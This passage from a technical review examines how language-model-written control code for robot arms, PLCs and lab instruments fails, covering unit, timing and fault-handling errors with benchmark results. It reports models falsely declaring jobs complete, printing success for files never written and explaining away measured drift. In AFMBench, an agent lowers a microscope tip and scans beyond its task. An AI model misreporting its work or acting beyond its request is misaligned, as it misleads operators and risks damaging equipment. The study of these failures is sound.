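Angles are harder to check. It takes three numbers to specify a gripper's position and three more to specify which way it points. For the wine bottle in the table below, the gripper consistently reached the planned spot near the cap, but usually at an angle from which it couldn't grasp the bottle. Sometimes it pushed the bottle away or damaged it.

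| Task in VoxPoser | Success with the briefest request | Success with the most detailed request |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a target | 73% | 83% |
| Grasp an object | 69% | 84% |
| Rotate | 68% | 81% |
| Slide a block to a target | 62% | 78% |
| Take out a light bulb | 58% | 70% |
| Change a clock | 57% | 72% |
| Put rubbish in a bin | 50% | 69% |
| Open a wine bottle | 14% | 27% |

These averages cover all eight models, and the two weakest, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen-turbo, lower them considerably. Much of their output was classed as Nonsense. The other six models give a better idea of which failures remain once a model can reliably write code that runs. With requests of medium detail, those six failed to open the bottle in 233 of 300 trials, and 185 of those failures were classed as Badpose.

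Ying and colleagues attribute some of these failures to the motion-planning software, which treats the gripper and the bottle as single points and so ignores their shapes. A newer model using the same planner would have the same problem unless it also worked out the angle of approach and included it in its code.

More detailed requests improved results on every task, although some of the improvement comes from the scoring. The most detailed requests described the limits of the workspace, and models sometimes answered that the object was out of reach. The researchers did not count that as a failure, even though the task was not completed. This seems fair, since a robot should decline an impossible task.

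Ying and colleagues also tried giving models feedback after a failed trial. The arm stopped and returned to its starting position, and a new prompt repeated the original request along with the failed code, a description of the four behaviors and advice on avoiding each. One round of this raised success rates by up to 35%, both in simulation and on a small real arm. The comparison was with single attempts, so part of the gain may come from having a second try rather than from the feedback. On real equipment, the second attempt also has to deal with anything the first one left out of place, such as a fallen bottle.

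Models sometimes invent the measurements they use to calculate a position. Chen and Huang (2023), in *Forgetful Large Language Models*, asked three early models for a program that would make a UR5 robot arm pick up a measuring cylinder at its midpoint and pour the contents into a beaker. The prompt included the objects' dimensions, but most of the programs used invented ones, and a wrong height for the cylinder puts its midpoint in the wrong place. None of the 30 trials succeeded. More than half succeeded after Chen and Huang stated the request more precisely and gave the models a function that looked up each object's dimensions. Today's models are much better at using the information in a prompt, but looking up a measurement is still safer than having a model retype it.

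### What unit-aware types and range checks can catch

In programming, a type is a label on a value that determines what the program may do with it. Most languages have one type for whole numbers and another for text, and many don't allow adding the two. Unit-aware types apply the same kind of check to physical quantities. In Allen's system, adding meters to feet is an error, even though both are lengths, unless the programmer explicitly converts one into the other.

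Such types can also catch mistakes in formulas. *Decidable By Construction* (Haynes, 2026) gives the example of subtracting mass times acceleration from a force. Mass times acceleration is in kg·m/s², which is the definition of the newton, so the compiler (the program that translates code for the processor) accepts the subtraction. If the programmer writes velocity instead of acceleration, the product is in kg·m/s, and the compiler rejects the program before it runs.

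Python has no units of its own, but add-on libraries such as Pint supply them. Most device interfaces accept only plain numbers, though, so the program has to remove the unit just before it sends the command:

```python
volume = 50 * ureg.microliter
pump.dispense(volume.to("milliliter").magnitude)
```

This code sends 0.05, which is correct for a pump that takes volumes in milliliters. If the model had written `"microliter"` in the second line, the program would have sent 50, and Pint would have raised no error, because it has no information about the pump. The Mars Climate Orbiter error also happened where one program passed numbers to another. It makes sense to put that last conversion in a single function for each device, have a person check it against the manual, and let the model move the device only through that function.

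Rupprecht and colleagues ran Modelica code in software that can check units if each variable has a type such as Concentration or Density. GPT-4o mostly gave its variables the generic type Real, which has no unit, so the software could not check them for unit errors.

A checker that considers only dimensions (whether something is a length, a time and so on) can miss errors in angles. The International System of Units treats a radian as a pure number, so the checker will accept a plain 90 as 90 radians. Conversion factors can also be wrong. Allen describes a program that defines a yard as 3 feet, a foot as 0.3048 meters and, through a typing error, a yard as 0.9 meters. The checker rejects these definitions because 3 × 0.3048 is 0.9144, not 0.9. It would have missed the error if the program had contained only the mistaken definition of a yard, with no others to compare it against.

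A range check is simpler because it only compares each value with a minimum and a maximum, and it works on plain numbers. Its usefulness depends on how well the limits were chosen. In the laser experiment, the limits suited the power supply but not the diode.

Both kinds of check can miss a value that has the right dimension and a believable size. In the longest-lived error of this kind in Chiang and He's log, which was also the longest-lived error overall, GPT-5.4 set the speed of the gas entering the furnace to 14.6 meters per second instead of 3.45. The test at that stage could not catch the error because it required the gas in the middle of the tube to move twice as fast as the gas at the inlet, and that ratio is the same whether or not the inlet speed is right. No one noticed the error for another thirteen prompts.

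The table shows how the errors in this section would fare.

| Error | Unit-aware types | Range check |
|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees read as 90 radians | Catch it if they distinguish degrees from radians | Catches it on a joint limited to a turn or two |
| `X10` read as inches | Miss it, because G-code is plain text | Catches it only if 254 mm is beyond the machine's travel |
| 50 microliters read as milliliters | Catch it if the pump's function declares its unit | Catches it if the limit suits the well and not just the pump |
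| +10 meters where down is positive | Miss it unless the type also includes the frame | Catches it if only negative heights are allowed |
| Joint positions off by 10% | Catch it if both scales have their own label | Misses it in most positions |
| Gas at 14.6 meters per second | Miss it | Misses it unless the limits are very tight |

The remedy for the gas speed is to calculate it separately. The gas flows at 100.5 cubic centimeters per minute, measured at atmospheric pressure and 0 °C. The furnace runs at about 1/950 of atmospheric pressure, so the gas expands to about 950 times its volume, and warming to the inlet temperature of 300 kelvin (27 °C) adds another 10%. Converted from minutes to seconds, the flow at the inlet is about 1,750 cubic centimeters per second. Dividing by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 square centimeters gives 345 centimeters per second, or 3.45 meters per second.

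The same calculation at 1,273 kelvin, the temperature in the hot part of the furnace, gives 14.6 meters per second. So the model may well have used the right formula and units but taken the temperature from the wrong end of the tube. A type or range check probably wouldn't catch this error, but someone with a calculator could find it in a couple of minutes.

Operators can often catch unit and axis errors by measuring instead of calculating. Before running a new script, an operator can command a 10 mm move along each axis, with nothing nearby to hit, and measure the result. A machine set to inches will overshoot at once, so it is a good idea to keep a hand on the stop button. A reversed axis will move the wrong way. A 10% error is only 1 mm on a move this short, so a longer move will show it more clearly.

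## Errors of timing, order and feedback

A program can send the right command with the right number and still fail because it assumes the equipment has carried out the command as soon as it is sent, and moves on too early. Such code works whenever the equipment responds quickly enough, so the mistake can go unnoticed through many successful runs.

### The gripper and the lift

The slow-gripper program described by Kim and colleagues makes this mistake. They give no timings for it, so suppose that the PLC scans every 10 ms and that the program waits half a second between closing the gripper and raising the lift:

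```
timer(IN := (step = 10), PT := T#500ms);
CASE step OF
  10: closeGripper := TRUE;
      IF timer.Q THEN step := 20; END_IF;
  20: raiseLift := TRUE;
END_CASE;
```

The timer runs while `step` is 10, and its output `Q` becomes true after 500 ms. Then `step` changes to 20 and the lift starts.

A gripper that closes in 0.4 seconds grips the workpiece before the timer runs out at about scan 50. One that takes 0.7 seconds needs another 20 scans. If the lift carries the gripper upward at 100 mm per second during those scans, the fingers finish closing 20 mm too high and may miss the workpiece, but the program continues as if the pickup had worked.

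A wait of one second would cover the slow gripper. But it would add half a second to every cycle, or about 40 minutes a day at 5,000 cycles, and it would still fail if the gripper never closed, for instance because its air supply was off. It is better to wait for a sensor, with a time limit:

```
timer(IN := (step = 10), PT := T#1500ms);
CASE step OF
  10: closeGripper := TRUE;
      IF partHeld THEN step := 20;
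      ELSIF timer.Q THEN step := 90;
      END_IF;
  20: raiseLift := partHeld;
  90: raiseLift := FALSE;
      gripFault := TRUE;
END_CASE;
```

Now the lift starts as soon as the gripper has the workpiece, whether that takes 0.4 seconds or 0.7. If the sensor hasn't detected a grip after 1.5 seconds, the program keeps the lift down and reports a fault. Without the time limit, the machine would wait forever for a missing workpiece and report nothing. Step 20 also stops the lift if the workpiece slips out on the way up.

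The sensor has to detect the condition the code depends on. A switch that trips when a gripper's fingers are fully closed will trip when they close on nothing, and it may never trip when they are holding a workpiece.

Kim and colleagues reminded the models in their instructions that sending a command doesn't prove the physical action has finished, but some programs still reported the job complete too early. Among the simulated runs that failed or broke a safety rule, GPT-5.5's programs did this in about 3% and Qwen3.5-Plus's in about 22%. These figures count only false reports that a whole job was complete, so they exclude timing errors within a job, such as starting a lift too early.

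### When a device accepts a command

Models that call device commands one at a time have the same problem, because a successful reply often means only that the device has accepted the command. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, had Claude models run a sputtering system, a vacuum machine that uses a plasma to knock atoms off a solid target and deposit them as a thin film. Every command that changed something returned as soon as the control software accepted it. If an interlock then blocked the action, only the event log showed it. The software also accepted one malformed power-supply command and discarded it without a log entry, so the supply stayed off.

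In one early attempt, no plasma formed. The agent could not detect this because the software linking it to the machine was returning an out-of-date power-supply reading. A researcher noticed and ordered the agent to abort.

The paper's remedy is to follow every command with a second call that reads the device's state. As the missing plasma shows, this works only if the reading is fresh. Reading the state also matters after a lost connection, when the program can't tell whether its last command ran. Resending the command could run it twice, so the link in this system automatically repeated only read requests. Even the abort command returned before the shutdown it triggered had finished, which took about 30 seconds.

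Some devices move off their target after reaching it. *Modular multi-axis stepper motor driver with remote control for use in microscopy* (2025) describes a microscope stage that sometimes drifts for a few seconds after a move, so a picture taken on arrival may show the wrong spot. Checking and correcting the position helps but takes time. The same test took 15 seconds with the loosest tolerance and 33 seconds with the tightest. A check that requires the exact position, with no tolerance, may never finish. Wang, Ward and colleagues found this in *AI-designed and AI-implemented control systems for bespoke scientific instrumentation* (2026) when a simulated scan stalled.

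A model can also get accurate feedback and explain it away. In *Words to World* (2026), models coordinate two robot arms to build with Lego bricks. In one test, a two-brick structure drifted about 21 mm, but the model attributed the drift to minor settling and reused the old coordinates.

### The order of statements within a scan

Each statement in a PLC program changes the stored values immediately. The next statement in the same scan uses the new values, so the order of statements matters.

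*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a shift register, a row of stored bits that all move one place when a signal arrives. Suppose four bits, Q0 to Q3, track bottles at four stations on a conveyor, and a 1 marks a faulty bottle. All four bottles are faulty, so the register holds 1111. When the conveyor moves one place and a good bottle arrives, the new input, D0, is 0, and the register should then hold 0111.

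The correct program starts at the far end, so it copies each old bit before overwriting it. GPT-4o's program started at the near end:

| Correct program | Bits afterward | GPT-4o's program | Bits afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Q3 := Q2` | 1111 | `Q0 := D0` | 0111 |
| `Q2 := Q1` | 1111 | `Q1 := Q0` | 0011 |
| `Q1 := Q0` | 1111 | `Q2 := Q1` | 0001 |
| `Q0 := D0` | 0111 | `Q3 := Q2` | 0000 |

In GPT-4o's version, the new 0 spreads through the whole register in one scan and erases the record of three faulty bottles. In Chen and colleagues' test, the outputs were wrong for two scans, and then a reset set every bit to 0 in both programs, so someone checking only the final outputs would have found no difference.

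Timers cause similar errors. One program in the study controlled a light with an off-delay timer, which keeps its output on for a while after the input goes off. The program called the timer before giving it the new motion-sensor reading, so the timer used the reading from the previous scan and the light came on one scan late. That delay hardly matters for a light, but on a conveyor moving at 2 meters per second, a cutter that fires one 10 ms scan late cuts 20 mm from the right place.

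Stored values can also make a program work once and then fail. In the gripper code above, the timer call comes before the `CASE` block, so it runs in every scan and the timer resets whenever `step` is not 10. If the call were inside step 10 with its input always true, the timer would never reset. When the second workpiece arrived, the timer would already have run out, and in the fixed-wait version the lift would start immediately.

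### Programs that compile and misbehave

CycleBench, a benchmark built by Chen and colleagues and published in October 2026, measures how often errors like these occur. It has 301 tasks based on existing Structured Text programs, mostly from public code collections. For each task, a model gets a description of what the program should do and a list of its inputs and outputs. The benchmark then runs the model's program and a hidden reference program on the same inputs, compares every output after every scan, and counts any difference as a failure.

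Eight models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, each attempted every task with a plain request and with three methods adapted from published ones that use compiler errors to repair the code. Of the 9,632 results, 83.99% compiled but 72.07% behaved correctly. Even with GPT-5.5 and a plain request, 97% compiled and 84% were correct, so about one in eight programs that compiled was wrong.

The gap grew with the length of the reference program. These are the results for plain requests, averaged over the eight models:

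| Lines in the reference program | Compiled | Correct | Share of compiled programs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 91% | 87% | 4% |
| 21–40 | 89% | 80% | 9% |
| 41–80 | 73% | 55% | 25% |
| Over 80 | 73% | 49% | 33% |

Successful compilation is therefore weaker evidence for a long program than for a short one, and most factory programs are much longer than 80 lines. Repairing compiler errors doesn't necessarily help either. One of the adapted methods, LLM4PLC, raised the share that compiled from 85% to 91%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 74%. (The adaptation left out the original method's formal verification, which might have caught some of the errors.)

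Given a plain request, five of the models wrote a total of 157 programs that ran to the end but gave wrong outputs. A reviewer examined all of them. The most common problem, in 43 programs, was updating an output wrongly. Another 35 had errors in arithmetic or at boundary values, and 25 had errors of timing or call order. These categories overlap somewhat. A second reviewer independently classified 40 of the failures and agreed with the first on 33.

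Many of the wrong outputs were temporary. In 144 of the 157 programs, the outputs went wrong and later matched the reference again within the same test. Chen and colleagues therefore counted how many failures a less frequent check would have missed:

| Scans checked | Failures missed, out of 157 |
|---|---|
| Every second scan | 11 |
| Every fifth scan | 34 |
| Every tenth scan | 47 |
| Only the final scan | 98 |

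All of these checks except the final-scan check also included the first and last scans of each test. Checking every fifth scan misses between 19 and 44 failures, depending on where the count begins. On a real line, a data logger that records once a second captures only one 10 ms scan in a hundred, so clean logs are little evidence that errors this short did not occur.

### What matching outputs can prove

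To pass CycleBench, a program must give the same outputs as the reference program for the test inputs. Half of the tasks have 15 scans or fewer in total, so the test can easily miss a fault in a rarely used branch. The reference program can also be wrong, although two PLC engineers reviewed the tasks and corrected some of the reference code.

Not every mismatch is a serious fault. Three of the 157 failures were differences in rounding or at a numerical boundary, and a harmless one-scan delay counts the same as a lost workpiece.

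For equipment, the bigger limitation is that the test inputs are fixed in advance, so the program's outputs can't change them. If the reference program for the gripper also waited a fixed half second, the faulty program would match it, because the test doesn't include a gripper that could be slow. Catching that mistake requires a closed-loop simulation, in which the program's outputs move a simulated machine that supplies the next inputs. *PLCWorld* works this way, and it accepts any program that completes the task within the rules.

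### Letting the model write its own tests

Chen and colleagues also tried to raise the scores with a method they call CycleGen. The model first writes tests from the task description. It then writes five versions of the program in a separate conversation, without access to those tests, and gets one chance to repair each version that doesn't compile. CycleGen then runs the tests and keeps the version that does best.

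Writing five versions of each program, making repairs and choosing a version by test results raised the share of correct programs from 74.6% to 83.3%, but the tests account for little of the gain. Writing five versions and taking the first that passed the initial compiler check brought the share to 79.9%, and adding the repairs brought it to 81.7%. Choosing by test results added the last 1.6 points and required the model to generate about 50% more text. It replaced a wrong program with a correct one 49 times and did the reverse 10 times.

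The model-written tests were often wrong. In a smaller trial on 24 tasks, 138 sets of tests ran reliably on the reference programs, but the programs fully passed only 75 of them. The other 63 each contained at least one incorrect expected output. The tests were better at finding faults. When the researchers put small errors into the reference programs, the sets that the original programs had passed caught 73% of the errors. Model-written tests are therefore useful for choosing between several drafts, but passing them is weak evidence that a program is safe to run.

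### Programs that wait forever

Tests written by the same model may also miss errors because the model can misread the task the same way in both the program and the tests. Kim and colleagues found a clear case in a program that GPT-5.5 wrote as part of a longer automated workflow. The program had to release a workpiece onto a receiver. The input X22 confirmed that the receiver had the workpiece, but the program treated X22 as a sign that the receiver was ready and wouldn't open the gripper until X22 was true.

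The program contained a circular wait, in which the gripper could not open until the receipt signal arrived, and the signal could not arrive until the gripper opened. In all three test conditions, the gripper stayed closed for the full 1,600 scans. The workflow had also written formal rules for checking the program, but they contained the same misreading, so the program passed the check.

A circular wait can also involve two jobs. Suppose one job has the robot arm and needs the heater, while another has the heater and needs the arm to remove its plate. Neither can continue, though neither job has an error that shows up when it runs alone. One remedy is for each job to reserve every device it needs before it starts, although some devices will then stand idle for longer.

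In a circular wait, the machine sits idle and shows no error message. This usually causes no damage, though a sample may stay too long on a hot plate. A time limit on every wait at least makes the program report a fault. It also helps to check what turns on each signal the program waits for, and whether the program itself is preventing that.

### Two jobs, one device

Two programs can also try to use the same device at once, even if each first checks that it is free. If both check within the same tenth of a second, both can find it free and start. To prevent this, checking and reserving the device have to happen in a single step that only one program can complete.

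*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system on a real instrument that separates a liquid sample into its components and identifies them by mass. A service on the instrument's computer grants one claim on the instrument at a time and runs queued requests in the order they arrive. During an experiment with 28 samples, a language-model agent made 465 tool calls. The software refused two submissions because another session was using the instrument, three because the sample was already in the queue, and one because the queue was full. It gave a reason each time, and the agent adjusted. The service later refused another request because someone was running the instrument directly from the manufacturer's software.

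The experiment had only six conflicts, but without the checks, any of them could have disturbed or wasted a measurement. Conflicts are probably more common where several agents and people share a bench.

A queue doesn't prevent a program from submitting the same faulty job twice. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a run that failed because its acquisition time was set to 1.64, when the nearest value the instrument permitted was 1.6. An old monitoring program then queued a second run with the same bad setting before the agent could switch to a new monitor. The agent stopped the whole series to avoid wasting more instrument time. It is safest to let only one program start or repeat jobs on a device, and to shut down old monitors before starting new ones.

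### Clocks that disagree

When two instruments record data separately, a program often uses their timestamps to match the readings. In Wang and colleagues' helium microscope, for example, the stage publishes its position and the detector publishes the signal strength, each with a timestamp, and the control program combines them into an image. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the code and reviewed each other's work, but Wang and colleagues warn that this kind of review can't reliably detect misaligned timestamps. Each piece of code can be correct on its own even when the clocks are out of sync.

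If a stage moves at 10 micrometers per second and the two clocks are 0.6 seconds apart, every reading is recorded 6 micrometers from its true position. When the stage scans every row in the same direction, the whole image shifts by 6 micrometers but shows no distortion. When it scans back and forth, neighboring rows shift in opposite directions and straight edges become jagged.

*Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems* (2026) reports server clocks more than 600 ms off, even with automatic synchronization switched on. Much smaller errors can matter in precise equipment. At the CHARA Array, a group of telescopes that combine their light, a clock occasionally fails to synchronize at startup. According to *CHARA Array Delay Lines* (2026), this can put the length of the light's path off by as much as 400 nanometers, compared with a usual error of about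 20 nanometers. Restarting the measuring computers fixed the problem.

The most reliable remedy is a single clock. The microscope in *An integrated quantitative single-objective light-sheet microscope for subcellular dynamics in embryos* (2025) has one timing card that triggers the mirror, the lasers and the camera. Its builders measured how long each device takes to respond and timed the commands to match. The control program loads the whole sequence onto the card beforehand, so a delay in the program can't disturb the timing.

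Many laboratories have instruments that can't share a clock. A quick way to test a scanning instrument for a timing delay is to scan one line forward and then backward over a sharp edge. If the edge appears in two places, the timestamps don't match or the detector is slow to respond. The delay is half the distance between the two positions, divided by the stage's speed.

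## Unsafe defaults and missing fault handling

Code can also fail because of what it leaves out. If a script doesn't set a speed for a move, the arm still moves at some speed, and if it doesn't handle a broken sensor, the machine still does something when the sensor breaks. These gaps are hard to find by reading the code because every line may be correct.

### When nobody states a value

A script for Universal Robots' UR5 arm can leave out the speed and acceleration of a joint movement. The line `movej(target)` then uses the defaults of 1.05 radians per second (about 60 degrees per second) and 1.4 radians per second squared.

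Those values are fine on a demonstration rig, where the arm swings an empty gripper through clear space. But if the same line moves a beaker 70 mm wide with the arm extended to 0.8 meters, the beaker accelerates at 1.4 × 0.8, or about 1.1 meters per second squared, as the base turns. The liquid then rises about 4 mm at the back wall, and the first slosh can go roughly twice as high, which is enough to spill liquid that starts 5 mm below the rim.

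Other defaults vary from one library to the next:

| Left out | Software | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit on a reply | pySerial, a Python library for serial ports | The program waits forever |
| Time limit on a reply | PyVISA, a Python library for test instruments | The program stops with an error after 2 seconds |
| When to change tips | Opentrons' `transfer()` command | The robot uses one tip for the whole transfer |

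So the same omission can freeze one program and interrupt another during a slow measurement. Some software also resends a command if no reply arrives, which can dispense a reagent twice.

A model may fill in a missing value with a plausible number, which is sometimes a good one. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), language models prepared the tip of a microscope that images surfaces atom by atom, partly by tapping the tip on the sample to reshape it. In one run, the model capped a control setting for the tapping at 1 micrometer per second, although its human teacher had only used 10. The gentler version worked. In an earlier training run, the model had ramped up gradually to the tapping amplitude, which made each tap far longer than planned, and the operator had to step in.

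A simple repair for hidden defaults is a function that has none:

```python
def move(target, *, speed, acceleration):
    arm.movej(target, a=acceleration, v=speed)
```

Python now raises an error if a call leaves out either value. The model will probably respond by guessing a number, but a reviewer can at least see the guess, unlike a hidden default, and compare it with what the arm is carrying.

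### Placeholders and missing constants

*When the Code Autopilot Breaks* sorts the errors in model-written code for small embedded devices into fourteen kinds. The main task was to write a program for an Arduino board that reads a color sensor and runs a small image-recognition model. GPT-4o succeeded in 15% to 30% of attempts, depending on the layout of the prompt. Of the five open models, Codestral 22B succeeded in about 11% of attempts, and the rest in 3% or fewer. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Most of the errors stopped the program from compiling, but some programs compiled and then did the wrong thing.

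Some of those programs contained placeholder logic, stand-in code that someone is supposed to replace later. One program read the color sensor but never ran the recognition model. In another part of the project, a script printed a success message and the name of an output file it had never written.

On a machine, the worst placeholder is one that stands in for a safety check:

```python
def lid_closed():
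    return True  # TODO: read the lid switch
```

A placeholder lid check that always passes lets the rest of the program run on a demonstration rig with no lid, but on a real centrifuge it lets the rotor start with the lid open. The placeholder should instead contain `raise NotImplementedError("lid switch not connected")`, so that the program stops until someone writes the real check.

The study also lists undeclared sensor constants among the faults that slip past early checks, but its example is a compiler error. The program used `TCS34725_INTEGRATIONTIME_700MS`, which sets the color sensor to collect light for 700 milliseconds, and the compiler had no definition for it. The repair is more likely to cause trouble. If the model deletes the constant, the program compiles, and Adafruit's widely used library for this sensor falls back on its default of 2.4 milliseconds. The sensor then collects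 light for about 1/290 of the intended time, and every color looks nearly black.

### What happens when something fails

A program with no fault handling can pass a normal test run because nothing fails during the test. Five omissions matter most in code that drives equipment.

**No time limit.** Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, gave language models a set of sample programs for an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip. Slightly shortened, the sample for taking an image waits like this:

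```python
scan.StartFrameUp()
while scan.IsScanning:
    time.sleep(3)
```

If the scan hangs, this loop never ends. If an image normally takes five minutes, a ten-minute limit is reasonable:

```python
scan.StartFrameUp()
deadline = time.monotonic() + 600
while scan.IsScanning:
    if time.monotonic() > deadline:
        scan.stop()
        raise TimeoutError("scan took over 10 minutes")
    time.sleep(3)
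```

This works only if `scan.IsScanning` returns. If the connection can wait forever, as a pySerial connection does by default, it needs its own timeout too.

**No reaction to a faulted sensor.** Many industrial thermometers report temperature as an electric current, for example 4 milliamperes for 0 °C and 20 for 100 °C. If the wire breaks, the current drops to zero, which the program converts to −25 °C. The line `heater := temperature < 60.0;` then keeps the heater on for good. The repair is to check the current first:

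```
sensorOK := (current >= 3.8) AND (current <= 20.5);
heater := sensorOK AND (temperature < 60.0);
```

In Python, a failed reading often arrives as the value "not a number", and every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false, so `if temperature > 60: heater.off()` doesn't switch the heater off. A sensor that has slipped off the heated plate is harder to catch, because it reports a believable 22 °C. Firmware for 3D printers usually handles this by shutting the heater off if the temperature doesn't rise soon enough after heating starts.

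**No safe state on reset.** A PLC can keep chosen values through a power cut, which is useful for a parts counter and dangerous for a motor. If the program stores `running` this way and contains `motor := running;`, the motor restarts as soon as power returns, perhaps while someone is clearing a jam. The program should clear the value in its first scan:

```
IF startButton THEN running := TRUE; END_IF;
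IF firstScan OR stopRequest THEN running := FALSE; END_IF;
motor := running;
```

The order of the lines matters because the later one takes effect if both conditions hold. A start button jammed in the "on" position would still restart the motor in the second scan, so a safer program responds only when the button changes from off to on.

**No shutdown after an exception.** In the heating script described earlier, an invented function stopped the program before it could switch anything off. Python's `finally` block addresses this, since it runs whether or not the code before it fails:

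```python
try:
    shaker.start(500)
    heater.set_temperature(75)
    time.sleep(600)
finally:
    try:
        heater.off()
    finally:
        shaker.stop()
```

The inner `try` is there because `heater.off()` can also fail, which would otherwise leave the shaker running. It's also worth looking for code that catches an error, prints it and continues to the next step, because this is arguably worse than no handling at all.

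Code written by a model may not handle a dropped connection safely. Suppose a script tells an arm to move at 0.1 meters per second until further notice, and the network fails. A typical repair by a model would catch the error and try to reconnect, but the arm would keep moving in the meantime. If reconnecting takes 20 seconds, the arm travels 2 meters unless it hits something first. It is safer if each speed command expires. If commands expire after 0.2 seconds, the arm moves only about 20 mm more before it starts to brake. The drone autopilot PX4 works on this principle and leaves its computer-controlled mode if new setpoints arrive less than twice a second. After reconnecting, the program should read the device's state before it sends more commands.

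### Why `finally` is not enough

A `finally` block runs only if Python is still running. This short program shows the problem on Linux or macOS:

```python
import os, signal
try:
    print("heater on", flush=True)
    os.kill(os.getpid(), signal.SIGKILL)
finally:
    print("heater off", flush=True)
```

The program prints "heater on" and nothing else. The fourth line makes the operating system kill the program before Python can run the last line. Linux kills a program the same way when the computer runs out of memory. The `finally` block also doesn't run after an ordinary `kill` command unless the program has set up a handler for it.

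Pressing Ctrl+C, by contrast, raises an exception inside Python, so the `finally` block normally runs. Someone who tests the shutdown code only by pressing Ctrl+C will conclude that it works. If the computer goes to sleep, the program stops partway without raising an exception, and the heater stays on.

The device therefore needs its own protection, usually a watchdog timer. This is a countdown inside the device that the program has to restart at regular intervals. If the program dies or the connection drops, the countdown reaches zero and the device goes to its fail-safe state. With a heater that has one, the main loop might look like this:

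```python
heater.start_watchdog(seconds=10)
while time.monotonic() < end_time:
    check_temperature()
    heater.reset_watchdog()
    time.sleep(2)
```

The code restarts the watchdog's countdown after the temperature check, so a check that hangs or raises an error also leads to a shutdown. A faulty version would restart the countdown from a background thread, which can keep running for hours after the main loop has frozen and prevent the watchdog from triggering a shutdown.

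The countdown should be shorter for devices that can do harm faster. A hot plate that gains 1 °C per second will overshoot by about 10 °C in 10 seconds, which may be acceptable. A 10-second countdown would be useless for the UR5, which moves 84 mm in a tenth of a second at its default speed and a reach of 0.8 meters. Some devices have a watchdog that stays off until a program enables it, which is itself an unsafe default. A device without a watchdog can use a separate timer or a hardwired stop instead.

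Someone also has to decide which state is safe for each device. A heater should switch off, but a cooling-water valve should usually fail open, a gripper holding a heavy part should stay closed, and a drone in the air should not cut its motors.

### A checklist for factory code

In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned faults like these into a checklist for a system that writes PLC programs with language models. The system was built mainly by the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA. The model first reads the existing project to find the real names of its signals and components. It then writes the program, reviews it against the checklist, which human developers wrote, compiles it, and runs a test copy with forced inputs. The model gets up to two repair attempts per check. Any edit cancels all earlier passes, so the new version has to be checked again.

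These are the items on the checklist that concern faults and omissions, each with a made-up example:

| Item | Example of the fault |
|---|---|
| Dangerous outputs during an alarm | A pump keeps running after a high-pressure alarm |
| Commands that exclude each other | A motor gets "forward" and "reverse" together |
| Control based on a faulted sensor | A heater follows a thermometer with a broken wire |
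| Fail-safe direction on fault and reset | A cooling valve closes when it should open |
| Calibrated ranges | The program scales a 0–10 bar sensor as 0–16 bar |
| Bypassed permissions | A maintenance override lets a machine start with its guard open |
| Outputs that nothing sets | The program declares an alarm light but never turns it on |
| Exact boundaries | The alarm sounds above 80 °C when it should sound at 80 °C |

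A refinery task in the study shows how easily the fail-safe direction goes wrong. The program had to use a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2500 when the flow transmitter failed, with the transmitter fault taking priority. An older system, Agents4PLC, wrote code that amounts to this:

```
IF transmitterFault THEN setpoint := 2500.0; END_IF;
IF lowFlow THEN setpoint := 500.0; END_IF;
```

If both conditions hold, the second line overwrites the first. Both could easily hold at once, because a failed transmitter may well read zero, which also counts as low flow. Replacing the second `IF` with an `ELSIF` in the same block prevents the overwrite. SemaPLC's first draft had a different error, using 2500 in both cases. The run with forced inputs exposed this error, and the model then corrected the program.

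Tu and colleagues tested SemaPLC with seven language models. On 117 tasks that each required one self-contained program, an average of 72.6% of the programs met at least four-fifths of the formal requirements. The best rival system averaged 63.9%, and the same models averaged 55.3% without SemaPLC's tools and guidance. On 65 tasks that required adding a section to an existing plant project, SemaPLC scored 52.2 out of 100 for matching the outputs of a reference program, against 31.4 for the best rival. With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the seven models, SemaPLC's lead on those tasks shrank to less than two points (65.4 against 63.6).

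The checklist review accounts for only part of this. When Tu and colleagues added the steps one at a time for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the plant-project score rose from 23.1 to 30.3 with the review, to 43.7 with compilation and to 54.1 with the test runs. The review also raised the share of programs that compiled, so not all of its 7-point gain came from better fault handling. They tried only one model and one order of steps, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

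These scores cover fault handling less fully than the checklist might suggest. Tu and colleagues don't count how often each fault on the list occurred, and the plant-project scores leave out outputs whose names mark them as alarms or faults. The tests did include sensor readings outside their limits. With every step switched on, 17.3% of all results were wrong values in those tests and 7.1% were wrong values in normal operation, but there may have been more tests with out-of-limit readings.

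### Actions nobody asked for

A request can also leave out where to stop. Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes add extra steps when this happens. Their paper, *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, presents AFMBench, a set of 100 tasks on a real microscope, ranging from changing one setting to taking and analyzing an image. Four models, all released by the end of 2024, each tried every task three times.

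| Model | Share of 300 trials that failed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% |

Most of GPT-4o's failures were coding errors, but in 5.7% of its trials (about 17) it strayed from its instructions, often by doing more than the task required. Mandal and colleagues call this sleepwalking. In their main example, the agent was asked only to change the type of cantilever, the tiny arm that carries the tip, in the microscope's software. It made the change, then also lowered the tip to the surface and scanned an image. Someone who changes that setting may be about to swap the cantilever by hand, so moving the tip then could break it or scratch the sample.

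Mandal and colleagues suggest that the models act from memory instead of following the request. Another possible explanation is the agent's standing instructions, which list three steps for taking an image: set the parameters, approach the surface if directed to, and scan. The agent may have treated the cantilever change as the first step and continued to the next ones.

The microscope system also has risky defaults. If a request for image analysis gives no file name, the tool opens the newest image in the folder. After a failed scan, that could be an image of the previous sample. The system lets a model rewrite and rerun failing code up to 20 times, and each rerun can move the microscope's tip again.

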